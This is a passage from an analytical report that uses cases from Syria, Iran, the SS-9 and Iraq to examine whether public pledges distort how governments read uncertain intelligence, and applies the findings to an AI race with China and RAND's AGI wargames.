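On 21 August rockets carrying a nerve agent hit suburbs of Damascus. The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013) gave a preliminary count of 1,429 dead, at least 426 of them children. Three hospitals took in about 3,600 patients with symptoms consistent with nerve agent exposure in under three hours. American sensors detected rocket launches from government territory about 90 minutes before the first report of a chemical attack on social media. American intelligence also intercepted communications in which a senior Syrian official confirmed that his side had used chemical weapons.

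In August the agencies had "high confidence", which they described as the strongest position they could take short of confirmation. They had used the same label in June, when Obama chose to send aid. The label covers a range, and the August evidence was surely better, but the biggest change was the death toll, about ten times the June estimate. The attack was also public, and the agencies had a hundred videos of it, so the administration could no longer present the central question as whether anything had happened.

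*The Obama Doctrine* (Goldberg, 2016) reports that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, warned Obama that the case was robust but not a "slam dunk". Obama decided to strike anyway, but announced on 31 August that he would first ask Congress to approve. Two days earlier, Britain's parliament had voted against joining in. At a summit in St Petersburg in September, Obama acknowledged that the American public also opposed a strike, according to Time's *Obama Admits Public Opposition To Syria Strike (Transcript)*. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Obama accepted before Congress had held a full vote.

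Obama backed away from the strike because he lacked support and had found an alternative. He did not go back to saying the evidence was too weak. He also tried to spread responsibility for the pledge. Legal Insurrection's *Two Red Lines* (2013), a post on a conservative blog, quotes him as saying that "my credibility is not on the line" and that the credibility of Congress and the international community was. He would have had little need to say this if he had expected no penalty for inaction. He later told Goldberg that "dropping bombs on someone to prove that you're willing to" do so was about the worst reason to use force.

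Obama's pledge probably still mattered. By June 2013 the Syrian war had killed more than 90,000 people without prompting American strikes, but one chemical attack nearly prompted them. However, governments had banned chemical weapons long before Obama spoke, and a president who had never mentioned a red line might also have felt obliged to respond to 1,429 deaths by gas.

Later investigations mostly supported the American reading. The United Nations confirmed the use of sarin on 21 August, although its inspectors had no mandate to say who was responsible. Rice (2013), in *Statement by National Security Advisor Susan E. Rice on the UN's Report*, welcomed the report as further evidence against Assad. In December 2013 the inspectors found credible information that chemical weapons had been used in March at Khan al-Assal, one of the incidents behind the June assessment. The victims included soldiers,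 and the inspectors could not verify the details without samples that had a proper chain of custody. A separate UN commission reported in 2014 that the chemicals from Khan al-Assal resembled those from the August attack, whose perpetrators probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile. So a real violation had already occurred when Obama held off in April, though he had little evidence he could have shown other governments at the time.

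### One reactor and two allies

The Syrian reactor is a useful comparison because the American and Israeli governments shared intelligence about the same building and made different choices.

On 9 October 2006, the day North Korea announced its first nuclear test, President George W. Bush had pledged to hold the country "fully accountable" if it transferred nuclear weapons or material to other states or to groups such as terrorists. American officials had also said that the most dangerous regimes must not acquire the most dangerous weapons. Israel had a reputation for acting on a similar principle. It had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and its prime minister, Menachem Begin, had declared that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it.

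American agencies had seen signs of nuclear contacts between North Korea and Syria for years. According to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), a transcript held by the Federation of American Scientists, analysts found a large building in satellite pictures of a site near the Euphrates that they called al-Kibar. From above, it had none of the usual features of a reactor, such as a visible cooling system. Syria had covered it with a false roof and thin outer walls. In the spring of 2007, the agencies obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some from inside the building. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts to the satellite pictures and concluded that the building held a reactor for making plutonium, copied from a North Korean design.

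They gave Bush four judgements, each with its own level of confidence.

| What the agencies told Bush | Confidence when Israel struck |
|---|---|
| The building is a nuclear reactor | High |
| North Korea and Syria have long cooperated on nuclear work | High |
| North Koreans are helping to build this reactor | Medium |
| The reactor's purpose is to make fuel for nuclear weapons | Low |

The officials' low confidence rating caused confusion. They believed that the reactor was for weapons and could think of no other sensible use for it, since it had no power lines and was a poor design for research. But they had found no weapon design work and no plant nearby to extract the plutonium, so they rated their confidence as low. One of them explained that the rating described how much evidence they had, not how sure they were. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Cloak and stagger* called this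 "linguistic fumbling". On the day of the briefing, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said simply that there was good reason to believe the reactor "was not intended for peaceful purposes".

The distinction between probability and confidence matters because the threshold for acting depends on how probable the threat is. An agency might put the probability of a weapons programme at 0.80 and still have low confidence in that estimate, because one new report could change it. A leader who takes "low confidence" to mean "improbable" will wait when the analysts' estimate would support acting.

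The intelligence agencies' low confidence may have influenced President Bush's decision not to bomb the site. In his memoir, *Decision Points*, Bush (2010) writes that Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked him to bomb it. He refused, saying he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies told him it was a weapons programme. The officials say they did tell him that, but with low confidence. Bush preferred to use diplomacy backed by the threat of force to get the reactor dismantled or permanently disabled before it ran. Vice President Dick Cheney heard the same assessment and still argued for an American strike. In *In My Time*, Cheney (2011) recalls that nobody else in the meeting agreed with him.

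Israel destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007 without asking for or receiving American permission. According to FAS, the officials said that Israel saw the reactor as an existential threat, and that Syria could have started it at any time, though it probably needed weeks or months of tests first. Waiting was about to become much riskier, because bombing a reactor after it has run can spread radioactive material.

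Geography accounts for much of the difference between the allies. Syria borders Israel, which is small enough for a few nuclear weapons to destroy. In the earlier example, the harm is 70 from a missed threat and 30 from a false alarm, so the threshold is 0.30. If a missed threat would do 270 in harm to a more exposed country, that country's threshold is 30/300, or 0.10. If both countries put the probability of a threat at 0.20, the first should wait and the second should attack, and the difference in harm explains both choices without a pledge. The United States also had an army in Iraq, where it had gone to war over weapons that did not exist.

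Israel didn't officially acknowledge the strike until 2018, which is further evidence that concern for its public reputation did little to force the attack. A government that strikes to show voters it keeps its word would normally claim the credit. Hardly anyone outside the two governments knew about the reactor before the attack, so the public could not have punished either leader for leaving it alone until somebody leaked the story or Syria revealed a weapon. Israeli leaders may still have felt bound by Begin's principle in private, but that motive is hard to separate from the fear that led Begin to state it.

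Bush's warning to North Korea had even less visible effect. He had threatened to act over "nuclear weapons or material", and an official could argue that help with building a reactor was neither. The project had also begun years before the warning, and officials dated one likely cargo delivery to the site only to 2006, without giving a month. After the strike, they became more confident that North Koreans had worked at al-Kibar, partly because a North Korean delegation soon visited Syria. Washington still did not punish North Korea, and doubt can't explain this restraint because officials had less doubt than before. Washington said nothing in public for seven months, which officials attributed to the fear that Syria would feel pressure to retaliate against Israel. It then disclosed the evidence, hoping to get a fuller account of North Korea's programmes from the ongoing nuclear talks. Congressional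 aides suspected that the aim was to "inoculate" those talks against critics (Washington Times' *Nuclear disclosure* (2008)).

Syria denied the allegation. Assad said the building had been "a military site under construction", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. But when Syria blew up the ruins to hide them, it exposed concrete structures that matched the interior photographs. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, which supported the central judgement. The lowest-rated judgement, that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, is still the least certain because investigators have not publicly identified the rest of such a programme.

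### Iran in 2025

Russell's *Q&A with David Makovsky* records a warning from Makovsky, an analyst of Israeli policy, that Israel should not count on repeating in Iran its apparent success in Syria. Iran's programme was much larger than Syria's. The intelligence problem was also different, because everyone knew roughly what Iran was making but disagreed about what its leaders meant to do with it.

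American presidents had promised for years that Iran would not get a nuclear weapon, without saying at what stage they would act. The day after Obama drew his red line on Syria, a reporter asked his spokesman why he didn't use the same standard for Iran (American Presidency Project). Michael Krepon, writing in 2013, thought Washington drew its red lines partly to delay or prevent an attack by Israel (Arms Control Wonk). If so, a president who appeared to hesitate risked losing influence over Israel as well as Iran.

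President Trump renewed the promise in a memorandum of 4 February 2025, which made it American policy to deny Iran a nuclear weapon. On 25 March his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told senators that the intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building one. She said the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. By mid-May the stock included more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA.

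These statements are consistent. In the 2008 briefing on Syria, officials explained that a nuclear weapons programme has three main parts: making the nuclear material, building a missile or other means of delivery, and designing the warhead (FAS). An American estimate of 2007 found that Iran had halted its weapons programme, and many readers took this to mean the danger had passed. The officials complained that Iran had stopped only the secret warhead work. It was still enriching uranium, which is enriched to a little under 4 per cent for power stations and about 90 per cent for weapons. In 2025 Iran was much closer to being able to build a bomb, but the agencies saw no decision to build one.

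Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and senior commanders on 13 June. Four days later, when reporters asked Trump about Gabbard's testimony, he answered "I don't care what she said" and claimed that Iran had been very close to having a weapon. On 22 June American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow.

Trump rejected an unusually good excuse to stay out of the war. His own intelligence chief had said publicly that the threat, strictly defined, did not exist. Some of his best-known supporters opposed joining the war, so he could have broken with his hawkish allies and suffered only tolerable political damage.

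Years of insisting that Iran wanted a bomb may have led Trump to find the same evidence more alarming than his analysts did. Or he and Gabbard may have been answering different questions, with her describing what Khamenei had decided and him describing what Iran could soon do. His pledge could cover either a decision to build a bomb or the ability to build one soon, because it didn't specify how close Iran could get. On 14 April, two months before Israel attacked, Trump told reporters that Iran was "fairly close" to having a weapon, so he held this view before there was a war to join. But he said it after making the pledge, and he could have meant Iran's intentions or its stock of uranium, so the remark doesn't show which explanation is right.

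The pledge alone was evidently not enough to make a president attack, since President Biden made a very similar promise and left office without bombing Iran. By 22 June Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences, which made an American raid safer. The United States was also the only country with a bomb thought capable of reaching Fordow. While Trump was still deciding, Emery argued in *The US, Iran, Israel and the future of the Middle East* that America's strategic ambiguity had failed, and urged him to commit firmly one way or the other. Trump had been vague about when he would act, but he could still decide to attack once it became less risky.

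Nobody can now check whether the June strikes prevented a weapon, because inspecting a bombed enrichment hall wouldn't reveal what Khamenei would have ordered the following year. The ruins at al-Kibar, by contrast, contained parts of a reactor. Early American estimates of the damage to Iran's programme also differed. A leaked preliminary assessment from the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at months, while the CIA director soon said rebuilding key facilities would take years.

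### The war of 2026

At the end of February 2026, eight months after the strikes, Trump went to war with Iran alongside Israel. He expected "a little excursion" lasting a few weeks. On 1 September, Saikal (2026) wrote in *Sanctions and bombs won't end the war in Iran* that the war was in its seventh month with no end in sight. Trump still wanted a nuclear deal and was also fighting to make Iran reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route that had been open before the war.

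Several critics have called this a trap, though they disagree about what causes it. In an essay for The Conversation, the political scientist Andrew Latham applied the term "commitment trap" to Israel, Iran and the United States. He argues that great powers make their worst mistakes when past efforts, losses and promises leave them unable to give up. This is broader than Sagan's version, which starts with a threat, because it includes past losses, which can keep a government fighting even if it never promised anything.

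Pape (2026), in *Why Escalation Favors Iran*, expects growing American and Israeli commitment to backfire and calls this danger an "Escalation Trap". *Miscellanea* (2026), an essay on the military history blog ACOUP, calls the decision to go to war an "extremely unwise gamble" that led into a trap. *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* blames America's shift from deterring Iran to compelling it, which increased the burden on Washington without making Iran comply.

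The demand over Hormuz supports the broader reading, because the war itself created the problem that Trump then felt unable to leave unsolved. The old nuclear pledge could have contributed to the decision in February, but by September it was one of several reasons for continuing. Comparing only false alarms and missed threats therefore leaves out a risk of preventive action. A strike that only delays a programme may leave the government facing the same choice within months, with its reputation now tied to ending the programme.

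### How far three cases can go

A public pledge doesn't always force a leader to attack on doubtful evidence, since Obama waited in April 2013 and Bush refused to bomb al-Kibar. Official doubt doesn't reliably prevent an attack either, as Trump's response to Gabbard shows. A leader who already wants to wait can evidently use doubt to justify waiting, but it is less clear that doubt would hold back a leader who wants to act.

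These three cases can't show how often either outcome happens. They are famous because somebody used force or came close to it. Historians would be much less likely to study a pledge that frightened a rival into stopping, or a worrying report that officials quietly dismissed. Obama's case also supports both sides, depending on whether one looks at April or late August.

Larger studies of crises measure other things. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, analysed 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. They examined whether one side's violent or non-violent opening move affected how the other responded, and how far this depended on factors such as military strength and allies. To estimate how often a pledge leads to a false alarm, researchers would also have to record what the government in each crisis had promised, what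 its analysts believed beforehand and how good their evidence was, and much of that information stays classified for decades.

A suspected AI project would resemble Iran's programme more than Syria's reactor, in that its purpose would be harder to establish. Photographs from inside al-Kibar could nearly settle what the building was for, because a plutonium reactor with no power lines has few innocent uses, whereas photographs from inside a data centre would show chips that could serve almost any purpose. As with Iran's uranium, outsiders might agree on the size of a rival's capability and still disagree about whether its leaders had decided to do anything dangerous with it. If a pledge is unclear about whether it refers to the capability or the decision, a president is free to choose after the evidence arrives.

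## Does having made a pledge change how the evidence is read?

A pledge can probably distort how a government reads evidence about a rival, though nobody seems to have measured this for AI. People who have stated a view and expect to defend it reason about it more one-sidedly. Leaders committed to a disputed policy have also pressed intelligence agencies for reports that support it, and in one Cold War case the agencies complied. But they changed a written estimate, which may not have matched what anyone believed. Governments also tend to make pledges about rivals they already fear, so pledges and alarm would occur together even if pledges did not affect how anyone read the evidence.

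### Defending a stated view

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested how people reason when they expect to justify themselves. They asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action quotas, tuition at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants believed that their answers would stay anonymous. Others expected to explain their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of this second group were told that the other participant was liberal, some that the other participant was conservative, and some nothing about the other participant's views.

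The researchers also randomized the order of the tasks. Some participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue and then marked their position on a scale. The rest marked their position first, so they had already committed themselves when they listed their thoughts.

Trained scorers then rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment was barbaric scored 1. Someone who felt that certain crimes deserved it but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3.

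| Whom the participant expected to face | Average complexity, thoughts first | Average complexity, position first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| A person with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People's thinking became simpler only when they had taken a position and also expected to defend it, although the result was borderline for those expecting to face a conservative. Taking a position made no real difference to people who expected to stay anonymous, which surprised the researchers. People who had not yet taken a position and expected to face a stranger with unknown views had the most complex thoughts of all, apparently because they tried to anticipate objections.

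A leader who makes a public pledge has taken a position and will have to defend it to legislators and journalists, which is the situation that narrowed people's thinking. A private conviction that a rival is dangerous might narrow a leader's thinking less.

The experiment doesn't show that a minister who had made a pledge would overestimate the threat. Participants gave opinions about values; they saw no new evidence and weren't asked for a probability. A minister could argue one-sidedly for his pledge and still put the chance of a Chinese breakthrough at 10 per cent. The differences were also modest for a seven-point scale.

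A pledge could make a leader miss a threat as easily as raise a false alarm. A leader who has promised to stop a rival may insist that the danger is real, to justify the promise, or that it is fading, to show that the promise is working. A leader who has promised to stay ahead has a motive to play down the rival's progress.

Other research on accountability has mixed results. According to a review from the National Academies, having to answer for a judgement sometimes makes people's probability estimates more accurate and leads them to take contrary evidence more seriously. Under other conditions, it makes them more defensive and more willing to keep investing in a failing project.

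### Old beliefs and new signals

Governments also interpret signals according to what they already believe about the sender. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) studied this in *The Price of Peace*, using the 2015 nuclear agreement, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. In two survey experiments with members of the American public, the people most likely to revise their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, and the concession pushed opinions further apart. Standard theories of costly signals imply instead that such a concession should reassure anyone who sees it.

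If China opened a large computing site to foreign inspectors, this evidence suggests that the American officials most worried about the site would be the least likely to relax. A pledge could contribute to this by deepening officials' suspicion or by attracting suspicious people to the government that made it. But Kertzer and colleagues studied people's existing beliefs and did not vary whether anyone had made a pledge.

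Americans seem to lean towards a hostile reading even without a pledge. In the survey experiment reported in *Quick on the Draw*, respondents believed a country was being aggressive when it mobilised a small part of its army, but did not believe it was being conciliatory when it withdrew even a large part. To show that a pledge makes officials more suspicious, researchers would have to find more suspicion than this baseline.

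Deciding in groups may make first impressions harder to change. Kertzer and his co-authors compared individuals with small groups and found that groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve and revised it less when given new information. If cabinet committees behave the same way, a frightening first report about a rival's AI could influence ministers for longer than it should, whatever they had pledged.

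### When leaders need the intelligence to agree

The analysts who assess a rival's AI usually haven't promised anything themselves. They are more like the participants who had taken no position but knew whom they would face, and who shifted their views towards their audience's. On a scale where higher numbers meant more liberal views, those who listed their thoughts first averaged 5.49 if they expected a liberal, 4.37 if they expected a conservative and 4.80 if they expected nobody. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock described what he calls elastic-band shifts, in which people move to their audience's position and snap back once the audience has gone.

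*Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008), the dissertation behind political scientist Joshua Rovner's book *Fixing the Facts*, explains why leaders might politicise intelligence, which he defines as manipulating estimates so that they reflect policy preferences. Politicisation is direct when a leader tries to change a particular conclusion by rewarding cooperative analysts and threatening the others, and indirect when he only hints at which conclusion he would welcome.

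Rovner finds it puzzling that leaders do this. They don't have to follow the intelligence, they have their own advisers, and they risk a scandal if they are caught. He attributes it to domestic politics. A leader who has publicly committed himself to a controversial policy has to win over its opponents, and an intelligence agency is unusually persuasive because people assume it knows secrets. If the agency disagrees with him, his opponents can also quote it against him.

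He tested this explanation on pairs of cases. The Johnson administration first ignored intelligence on Vietnam and later politicised it. The Nixon and Ford administrations differed in other ways, but both politicised intelligence on Soviet nuclear forces. The last pair was the American and British governments before the Iraq war. He judged that domestic politics explained the cases better than the psychology of the people involved or how the agencies were organised.

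Rovner warns that analysts under pressure become attached to the conclusion they have given, which makes it harder for them to learn from new information. This effect can outlast the dispute that caused it, and mistrust between leaders and agencies can persist for years.

Rovner's explanation depends on the policy being controversial. Few American politicians oppose leading the world in AI, so a president hardly needs secret intelligence to win support for that promise. A president would have more reason to want an intelligence estimate that supports a measure dividing Congress or the industry, such as restricting chip exports.

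### The SS-9 dispute

The closest historical match to a dispute over an ambiguous AI signal may be a 1969 argument about a Soviet missile. That March, President Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of interceptors to protect American nuclear missiles from a Soviet attack. Many senators doubted that the country needed any of the twelve sites he planned.

The administration defended Safeguard by pointing to the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile. It claimed that the Soviet Union had equipped the SS-9 with MIRVs, multiple warheads that could each strike a different target. With these, Moscow might be able to destroy America's missiles and bombers in one attack, before Washington could respond.

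The Soviet Union had tested an SS-9 missile with three warheads, and American officials disagreed over whether each warhead could be aimed separately. The CIA said the Soviets had not tested separately aimed warheads, known as MIRVs, on the missile, Time reports. The White House relied heavily on a more alarming analysis by TRW, a private contractor. Officials assessing a rival's new computing site could likewise agree on what had been built but disagree about the capability it revealed.

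Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) describes what followed. Nixon cited "new intelligence" about the Soviet threat, although his main sources were outside the intelligence agencies. The CIA kept disputing the claim that spring, and the White House feared that hostile senators would use the agency's doubts to defeat Safeguard. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, reminded intelligence leaders of what the president and the defence secretary had said, and asked whether they were "going to argue with them". The agencies eventually reversed their conclusions, which Rovner attributes to sustained pressure, and the administration won a narrow vote.

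Kissinger's question, as reported, is unusually direct evidence that a public position affected an estimate, because he appealed to what the president had said instead of to the missile tests. The CIA had also recorded its view before the pressure began, so the later estimate can be compared with it, which isn't possible in most cases.

Whether anyone's beliefs changed is much less clear. According to Time, Helms knew the claim about MIRVs was untrue and spent most of 1969 trying to persuade Nixon and Kissinger of this. A later Senate investigation found that he cut a passage from that year's estimate of Soviet forces which said the Soviet Union was unlikely to seek the ability to disarm America in a first strike. He did so after an aide to the defence secretary told him that the passage contradicted the secretary's public position. Helms probably still believed the passage when he cut it.

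Nixon's own beliefs are harder to establish. He may have trusted TRW, or he may have used the claim only because he needed votes. In that case, the commitment to Safeguard changed what senators were given to read but not how Nixon himself read the evidence. Someone who read the estimate a year later might not have known how the agencies had arrived at it.

The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973, so the administration's warning was about four years early. The false alarm mostly cost money. Safeguard's only completed site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it. Nixon had committed himself to building a defence. The same distorted estimate would have been far more dangerous if he had promised to attack Soviet missiles.

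### The missile gap

A decade earlier, American officials had made a larger mistake about Soviet missiles. The Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. It based the forecast on what Soviet factories could produce, according to Minval, an Azerbaijani news site summarising a 2026 article in Foreign Policy. Production capacity was a poor guide to the number of missiles, much as a stock of advanced chips is a poor guide to what a country's AI can do.

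John F. Kennedy made closing this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Within weeks of his inauguration, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, which embarrassed the White House. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had satellite photographs of Soviet bases and had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The CIA study of the episode is Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain: Resolving the Missile Gap with Technology*.

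Kennedy's administration accepted the correction, and a senior Pentagon official said publicly that October that American nuclear forces were far stronger. Evidently, a leader's public commitment doesn't always determine how his government reads the evidence. But the abilities of an unreleased AI model are harder to assess than the number of missiles on launch pads.

The United States did not buy fewer missiles when the estimate fell. Kennedy had asked Congress in March 1961 for more missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman missiles, and the country went on to deploy 1,000 Minutemen. His campaign promise may have made it awkward to buy fewer, in which case it constrained his purchases without changing how the evidence was read. But there were other reasons to keep buying. The Air Force wanted many more than 1,000, and McNamara later explained that the government had been guarding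 against what the Soviet Union might build later.

The Air Force's forecast can also be explained without a pledge. A service that operates missiles gains money and influence when the enemy appears to have many. The AI laboratories and military departments that warn about China have a similar interest.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Rovner thinks the George W. Bush administration treated intelligence on Iraq much as Nixon's had treated intelligence on the SS-9. Both administrations distrusted the intelligence agencies and, in his view, manipulated estimates to match their public statements. The order of events fits this account. Vice President Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, but the agencies did not finish their main estimate of those weapons until October. American teams that searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles.

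The publisher's description of Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* makes a more moderate claim, that pressure from the administration "contributed to" flawed intelligence. Even that is disputed. Inquiries by the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2004 and a presidential commission in 2005 found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements about Iraq's weapons, though the commission did say that analysts had worked in an environment that didn't encourage scepticism. These findings are compatible with indirect politicisation, which can leave little trace for an inquiry to find.

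Analysts also had reasons of their own to suspect Iraq. Saddam had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had obstructed inspectors for years. Intelligence services in France and Germany, whose governments opposed the war, suspected he still had banned weapons. An American analyst could easily have reached the same wrong conclusion even if Bush and Cheney had said nothing.

The Bush administration's public position on Iraq may have affected how certain the intelligence sounded more than what it concluded. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) note in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that public officials gave the impression that the intelligence was reliable, when the judgements depended on circumstantial evidence and questionable informants. They suggest that leaders who understood this might have found the war harder to justify, even if they still thought Iraq was probably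 developing weapons of mass destruction. A leader who has taken a public position may do as much harm by removing the caveats from an estimate as by changing its conclusion.

### Disagreement without a pledge

Leaders and intelligence agencies often judge the same rival differently for reasons unrelated to pledges. The leaders Yarhi-Milo studied, for example, trusted their personal impressions, while intelligence agencies focused on the rival's weapons.

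If a leader and his intelligence chief rely on different sources, a disagreement between them is much weaker evidence that a pledge shaped his judgment. Suppose a president who has pledged to stay ahead in AI is far more worried about China than his director of national intelligence. The pledge might explain the difference, but he might also have had an alarming conversation with an AI laboratory's chief executive while her analysts were counting chips. Trump and Gabbard could also have disagreed over Iran because they relied on different sources. A better test would be whether a leader starts relying on different evidence after making a pledge.

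Experimental evidence also indicates that security officials pay attention to probabilities. Friedman and colleagues gave invented scenarios to 208 officials at the National War College, most of them military officers. In one scenario, officials considered a proposed hostage rescue, with analysts estimating an 80, 65 or 50 per cent chance that the hostages were at the suspected location. The officials generally supported actions when the estimates were favourable and opposed them when the estimates were unfavourable.

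Officials also responded differently depending on whether they read a probability as a phrase, such as "likely", or as the equivalent number. In a second group of 199 officials, who saw only the 65 per cent version of the hostage scenario, using the number instead of the phrase lowered average support for the rescue from 5.33 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale. It also raised support for waiting for more information from 3.14 to 4.11. In the War College group, numbers had no clear overall effect on support for acting, but they made officials more willing to wait.

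A precise estimate therefore seems to encourage caution, the opposite of what many intelligence professionals had feared. But none of these officials had promised to rescue the hostages, so the experiment shows only that officials respond sensibly to probabilities in scenarios where they have no position to defend.

In a second experiment, officials estimated probabilities themselves, on questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those using numbers were more overconfident than those using words, especially if they were poor estimators to begin with. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements. Officials can be overconfident without having made a pledge, so overconfidence about a rival's AI isn't good evidence that a pledge has distorted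 anyone's judgement.

### Which came first?

A government that already fears a rival's AI capability has an obvious reason to make an AI pledge. Finding that governments with strong AI pledges were also the most alarmed would therefore be very weak evidence that the pledges caused the alarm.

Measuring changes in alarm helps, but it can mislead when groups start from different estimates. Suppose officials who made a pledge initially put the probability that the rival is close to a breakthrough at 0.20, and officials who made no pledge put it at 0.10. Both groups then see evidence that they judge twice as likely if the rival is close as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the first group's estimate rises by 13 percentage points to 0.33 and the second's by 8 to 0.18, although both gave the evidence the same weight. Researchers would need to compare those weights.

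Timing can rule out some explanations. If officials' estimates rose before their leader made the pledge and then stayed level, fear probably caused the pledge. If the estimates rose afterwards without new public evidence, the pledge is a more plausible cause, but officials may have learned something secret in the meantime.

Inherited pledges would be especially useful for testing whether a pledge changes how officials read evidence, because an official who takes over someone else's promise did not make it out of fear of the rival. Researchers could record her estimate of the rival's AI capability before she takes office and again after she has defended the promise for some months. AI strategies as short-lived as Biden's may not last long enough for this, and officials who accept such a job may already agree with the promise.

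Researchers could also compare how a government reads evidence that bears on its pledge with how it reads evidence that doesn't. Nixon needed a threat to American missile silos to justify Safeguard. If his commitment distorted the estimates, it should have distorted those of the SS-9 more than those of Soviet submarines or tanks, whereas a general rise in fear of the Soviet Union would have affected all of them. The same comparison could work for AI if a government pledged to stop a rival's cyber models but said nothing about its medical ones.

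Randomly assigning pledges is the clearest way to test whether they change how people read evidence. Tetlock and colleagues randomly chose who stated a position first, so those people could have held stronger views beforehand only by chance. Researchers could assign pledges to officials in an invented crisis in the same way.

### The evidence on AI

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a forthcoming paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others to describe how American leaders came to talk about an AI race with China. It traces the American fear of losing that race to 2017. China published its 2030 target for AI that year, and technology companies and defence contractors took notice immediately. On this account, one country's position pledge affected how people in the other read its intentions.

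Companies soon found the race useful. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over the same period, the contractors Palantir and Scale AI warned about China and won large defence contracts. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

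If companies persuade officials both that China is dangerous and that they should promise American dominance, the fear and the promise will appear together without either causing the other. The article doesn't establish how much of the fear came from lobbying, and its author accepts that some of the people warning about China have legitimate concerns. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which the article names among the organisations that shaped American policy.

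The 2026 Foreign Policy article makes a different criticism of Washington. In Minval's summary, it compares the AI race with the missile gap and argues that American officials are wrong to concentrate on the most advanced models, where China is a few months behind, while Beijing judges its success by how widely people and factories use AI. China's "AI Plus" plan aims for 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, though it is unclear exactly what those percentages measure. In mid-September, seven of the nine most popular models on the OpenRouter platform were Chinese.

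If the argument is right, a pledge may affect which evidence officials look for before it affects how they interpret it. A government that has pledged to have the world's most powerful AI systems needs to know whose model is best, so it will pay for tests that compare models. It has less reason to count the factories using Chinese models. But the article relies on a historical analogy and does not study what officials were watching before and after they made the pledge. American officials could also be concentrating on advanced models because those models seem most likely to be dangerous.

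The comparison with the missile gap is also loose. The Air Force was wrong about the number of Soviet missiles, and satellite photographs corrected the error within a few years. Foreign Policy's complaint is about what counts as winning, and better photographs would not settle that.

Neither piece of work measures how officials judged China's AI before and after a pledge. Washington's reactions to DeepSeek's R1 don't allow that comparison, because they came after the promise of dominance. A clean comparison for the United States may no longer be possible, because Trump signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI in February 2019, and any earlier estimate would concern systems far weaker than the ones officials worry about now.

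## What do exercises and simulations of deterrence under uncertainty show?

None of the exercises and simulations described below randomly varied whether a government had already made a pledge, but they show a good deal about what else influences its response to doubtful evidence. In RAND's exercises on AGI, participants who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response to the same intelligence. When language models played the leaders of nuclear powers, threats seldom made the opponent back down, though it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the models and how much to the game.

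### Two Moonshots

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI. RAND says they simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Girven, writing for the RAND centre behind the series, counted 52 two-hour runs of its scenarios in about a year. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. He put the total at 1,400 player hours, an average of 13 or 14 people per run.

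*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. American intelligence agencies first told the players that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked for direct government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI. A simulated National Security Advisor led the discussion, and the players recommended a response to the president.

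The intelligence described a decision and a schedule, not a working system. China could have spent the whole $200 billion and still missed its date by a decade, so the players had to judge whether 12 months was technically plausible. They faced the same difficulty with the American company's claim, and the company wanted public money. A government that has promised to stay ahead would struggle to apply its promise in this situation, because it would be unsure of both its own position and its rival's.

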